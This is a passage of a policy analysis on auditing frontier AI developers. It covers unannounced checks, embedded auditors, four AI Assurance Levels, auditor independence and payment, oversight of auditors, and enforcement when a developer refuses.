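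AI developers update their products far more often than companies in most regulated industries, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Requiring an audit for every update would delay harmless improvements, but letting the developer decide which updates count would give it back control of the timing. As a partial solution, Brundage and colleagues propose software that detects changes to a model from the outside, without relying on the developer to report them. These tools are at an early stage, and researchers don't yet know how reliable they are.

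Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Because these tests were voluntary, they don't show how developers would respond if a compulsory audit delayed an important release.

### Checks without warning

A developer that knows when the auditor is coming can follow its rules that day. Suppose Tarn breaks its two-signature rule for copying model weights 30% of the time, and Pell makes four checks at independent random times. If each check detects any breach under way at that moment, the chance that all four find nothing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

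1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

If Tarn picks the dates and complies on those days, the chance is zero, however many checks Pell makes.

Both assumptions about what a check can find are too simple, because Pell might miss a breach that is under way during a check and might find an old one in Tarn's records. The table shows the chance that at least one of four checks detects a breach under different assumptions.

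| What each check can find | Random times | Dates Tarn chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Every current breach, no past breaches | 76% | 0% |
| 60% of current breaches, no past breaches | 55% | 0% |
| 60% of current breaches, plus a 20% chance of finding a past breach in the records | 81% | 59% |

Surprise visits therefore matter most when a breach leaves no trace. If Tarn's system permanently logs every copy of the weights, Pell can find missing signatures months later, so the date of its visit matters less. But Pell has to be there to catch staff ignoring a safety alarm if nobody writes it down. The 59% figure also depends on each search of the records being independent of the others. If Tarn had deleted the relevant entries, all four searches would miss the breach for the same reason.

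*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes how TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, missed fraud by PIP, a French manufacturer that used cheap industrial silicone in breast implants TÜV was responsible for assessing. A patient argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections and that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make such inspections or examine such records. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent. EU rules adopted since the scandal require unannounced visits.

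Surprise visits to an AI company create a security risk because guards would have to admit strangers at short notice to buildings that hold extremely valuable secrets. The state could reduce this risk by vetting inspectors in advance and keeping only the date secret. Pell could also request last week's copying log at an hour's notice without visiting.

Unannounced checks appeared to make auditors more honest in Gujarat, but the case for using them on frontier developers is still based on argument rather than direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues reserve regular unannounced inspections for their strictest kind of audit, which they consider infeasible for now. That seems too cautious for surprise log requests, which require no new technology.

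### Auditors who stay on site

Keeping auditors on site all the time also denies a developer advance warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors who can see at least as much as an ordinary employee. American regulators already keep staff on site at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants, so the method has a long record outside AI.

Some monitoring could be automated. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could send the auditor a small, agreed signal that a data center was still running the audited model and not training a new one. Nobody could use it to send commands back in. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. These proofs still need too much computing power for practical use at scale.

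Permanent access creates more opportunities for someone to steal the model's weights or for a careless auditor to leak them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on monitored devices or at the company's offices, and that the most sensitive material be divided among several people. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that keeps both the model and the evaluator's questions private, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Replacing individual auditors every year or two would limit the friendships that onsite work encourages, but their successors would need training.

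### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can spend three weeks or three years at a company, and the public can't tell which from the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
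|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, sample logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
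| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Pell would read Tarn's two-signature rule and ask the head of security whether staff follow it. At AAL-2, it would compare a sample of copying logs with the signatures and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, it could watch the copying as it happened. At AAL-4, it would assume Tarn might be cheating and test whether somebody could have altered the logs.

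Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

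For a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue, so cost is a weak objection to AAL-2. A multiyear audit at $5 million a year would cost 1%, which is harder to justify for a company whose models pose little danger. Brundage and colleagues answer that the assurance level should rise with the risk.

Illinois doesn't specify a level of assurance, so Pell could arguably satisfy the act with work not much deeper than AAL-1. Customers might still assume that Pell had examined everything. Langenbucher expects this "expectation gap" to be wider in AI than in accounting, because people who can't judge an AI system themselves will treat a narrow certificate as broad approval. Stating the level in the report would help readers who know what the levels mean.

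A developer can weaken an audit at any level by withholding evidence. If the developer refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the missing evidence as a sign that something is wrong (an "adverse inference"). Financial auditors already have standards for this. The developer may have a legitimate security reason to refuse, so an arbitrator would need to settle such disputes quickly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding employees who reveal hidden computing use or other serious omissions. Rewards cost little when there is nothing to report, but they could attract false claims.

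### Who chooses and pays

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't seek out the auditor that accepts the weakest terms. The share and waiting-period rules would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best, since AI experts often own private-company shares that they can't easily sell. Recent employees could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

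Unlike these measures, having a public body assign auditors would stop them from worrying about next year's contract. Public assignment was part of the package of changes that made audits more accurate in Gujarat. The EU's AI Act also takes away the choice of assessor in a few cases. Langenbucher notes that when police, immigration or asylum authorities put certain high-risk systems into service, a public supervisor must carry out the assessment that a private body would otherwise do. Those duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well this works.

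The strongest argument against having the state assign auditors is that few people have the necessary expertise. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. A random draw could give a developer an auditor that knows nothing about biological weapons. But the state could assign only the lead auditor and let it hire specialists, and Brundage and colleagues propose training university researchers to join such teams. To prevent delay, a law could require officials to name the auditor before the year begins and let the developer choose from an approved list if they miss that deadline.

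Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the developer pay for its audits, including payment by insurers or business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. A 0.1% levy on a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million a year, probably enough for a continuous audit. Companies with good safety records might object to paying for audits of riskier competitors, though the levy could charge companies more if they need deeper audits.

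Insurers have a financial reason to want an accurate report, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI, and an insurer's loss stops at the limit of its policy, so it would care less about the difference between a billion-dollar accident and a much larger one. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They found little evidence on how well any of these payment models work and don't recommend one, but they want companies to have stopped paying their auditors directly by the time they have an AAL-3 audit.

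Rotation, which limits how long an auditor may keep a client, is a weaker remedy. EU platforms, Gujarat's factories and some credit-rating agencies already have such limits. A new auditor has less reason to defend its predecessor's mistakes, but it needs months to learn the company's systems, and Tarn can still choose a lenient replacement. Rotation also conflicts with AAL-3, which depends on the lead auditor staying for several years. A possible compromise is a fixed term of perhaps four years that Tarn can neither cancel nor renew. Pell would have time to learn the systems and no renewal to seek, though it might still hope for consulting work afterward.

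### Checking the auditors

If a developer keeps the right to choose its auditor, officials can still make it risky for the auditor to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect finished audits, withdraw accreditation and impose fines. In some cases it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Being outside the normal government pay scale would let it compete with AI companies for staff.

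The AI industry, the auditors or a government could capture such a body and make it serve their own interests. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues would give many board seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries and let several governments appoint and remove members. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts show that a single government can weaken an inspector without abolishing it. Several governments would be harder to capture than one, but they might take years to agree on a standard.

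Langenbucher would rely more on rules about who may act as an auditor than on punishment afterward. Her model is the EU's notified bodies, which are mostly private organizations that a public authority approves to certify products. Under the AI Act, a notified body must have competent staff and be independent of the company it assesses and that company's competitors. It may not sell consulting services that could compromise its judgment. Langenbucher also wants the developer to have something like a board audit committee, with members who understand both AI and law. Pell could take a concern to this committee without going through the executives whose work it had criticized.

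Langenbucher opposes strict liability, under which an auditor would have to pay for harm from a model it had approved even if it had done careful work. Supporters of strict liability in finance argue that it saves courts from deciding how much care was reasonable. Langenbucher replies that AI auditors work with unsettled concepts and usually see only part of a system, so they often can't prevent the harm. Under strict liability, she argues, they would demand excessive precautions to protect themselves, and insurance would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues add that small auditors might refuse the most dangerous systems, which most need an audit. They favor legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as somebody remains liable for the harm.

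These are good reasons not to punish careful auditors, but they don't justify protecting negligent ones. Langenbucher herself notes that a new firm with no reputation to lose may find it rational to please its clients. Accreditation, like the FRONTIER bill's licenses, addresses this only if officials find out about bad audits. Ordinary negligence law is an unreliable substitute, since German and French courts reached opposite results over the same certifier in the implant case.

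Langenbucher proposes that auditors publish their general methods and standards, and report each company's result as a short certificate or score. Other auditors could then copy good methods and criticize poor ones. She accepts that this would expose some of an auditor's trade secrets and might lock in standards too early, but she considers opaque certificates worse.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some methods secret, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. Auditors can do this and still publish how they test, as long as they withhold the questions. The certificate is a bigger problem because, if Pell gave Tarn 80 out of 100, readers couldn't tell whether Tarn lost points for late paperwork or for an untested biological weapons risk. The redacted report that Illinois requires should tell them more.

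### Government auditors

Government inspectors have no client to please, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or adapt quickly enough. They argue that relying mostly on private firms also keeps any single institution from controlling the oversight of AI. They propose that private auditors do the work while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligence.

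Their own figures weaken the argument about expertise. They list the UK AI Security Institute as having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more staff than METR or Apollo Research. A government willing to pay can evidently build such a team. However, the American equivalent has much less money, and a future government could cut either budget. Tests by these institutes have also depended on developers' cooperation, so they demonstrate public expertise without showing whether governments can compel developers to cooperate.

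A mixed system could give private auditors and government specialists the work each does better. Private auditors could check whether Tarn followed its framework, while the specialists tested for dangers that involve secret information, such as weapons designs. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government involvement for this reason. Tarn might object if both teams requested the same evidence, but they could reduce the duplication by sharing logs.

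### If the developer refuses

An assigned auditor with a firm deadline can't do much if Tarn refuses to let it in. The strongest remedy is to make a developer's permission to operate lapse without a current audit. Langenbucher explains that an auditor can disrupt misconduct by withholding approval, but only if its client needs that approval. The threat of delisting probably helped open China's audit files, but nobody has used such a rule to enforce a safety audit of a frontier developer.

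If Tarn earned $2 billion a year, one day without permission to sell could cost it about $5.5 million in revenue, more than the $3 million it saved in the earlier example by skipping the audit. But hospitals and other customers would also lose the service, so a law could make the threat more credible by first stopping only new releases. The law could also allow an extension when Pell caused the delay. Otherwise, Pell could demand a higher fee as the deadline approached.

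The AI Act is more cautious. If a notified body finds that a system it certified no longer meets the requirements, it can withdraw the certificate, but it must act proportionately and give reasons, and the company can appeal. These safeguards protect a company from an auditor's mistakes, so they are less necessary when the only question is whether a report has arrived.

Daily fines harm customers less. Suppose a 90-day delay is worth $3 million to Tarn because it hides a bad finding until after a product launch. An automatic fine would need to exceed $33,333 a day to make the delay unprofitable. If officials had only a 9% chance of collecting it, the fine would need to exceed about $370,000 a day. The FRONTIER bill includes daily fines large enough to do this, but it doesn't clearly apply them to late reports. A rich company may treat a fine as a fee for extra time, so the amount would have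 to rise with revenue or with the length of the delay.

A regulator could also appoint the auditor and bill the developer. British financial regulators can already do this under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets them appoint a "skilled person" to report on a firm at the firm's expense. An AI regulator could be allowed to use the same power once an audit report was 60 days late, or when it suspected that an audit was shallow. The developer might object that the regulator had no reason to keep the cost down, so the law could require published rates and allow the developer to challenge the bill. The appointed auditor would still need a legal right to see the developer's logs.

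Letting outsiders sue over frontier AI audits is still only a proposal, but it would help if officials were too busy or too friendly with the industry to act. The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters, usually after 60 days' notice, and use the pollution figures companies must report as evidence. A missing audit report would be just as easy to prove. A shallow audit would be much harder to prove because outsiders can't see the evidence, and a company could sue to obtain a competitor's secrets. Legislators could limit these suits to missing or late reports and let the court order only publication and legal costs.

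### Starting with what auditors can already do

There aren't enough auditors to give every developer the deepest audit at once, and Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring it would encourage firms to cut corners. They propose starting with pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and with published assessments of how many good audits the industry can provide. Governments could then refuse to buy AI for fields such as health and defense unless the developer had passed an audit at a set level. A general legal duty could follow, with deeper audits for companies above higher thresholds. Meanwhile, the leading companies would run trials of AAL-3 and later AAL-4.

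This order gives auditors time to learn, but developers may build dangerous models before the stricter audits are ready. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the trials to start urgently, using methods that already exist, such as intensive background checks on auditors. A legislature could also write the later stages into the first law with fixed dates, so that developers couldn't delay them by lobbying against each new step. But officials would need the power to postpone a stage if auditors weren't ready, and that would give developers a reason to keep arguing that they aren't.

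Government purchasing rules also miss companies that don't sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize releasing products, as a company that customers can't easily pressure. The revenue thresholds in Illinois and the FRONTIER bill would similarly exempt a laboratory with no revenue from audits, however capable its models were.
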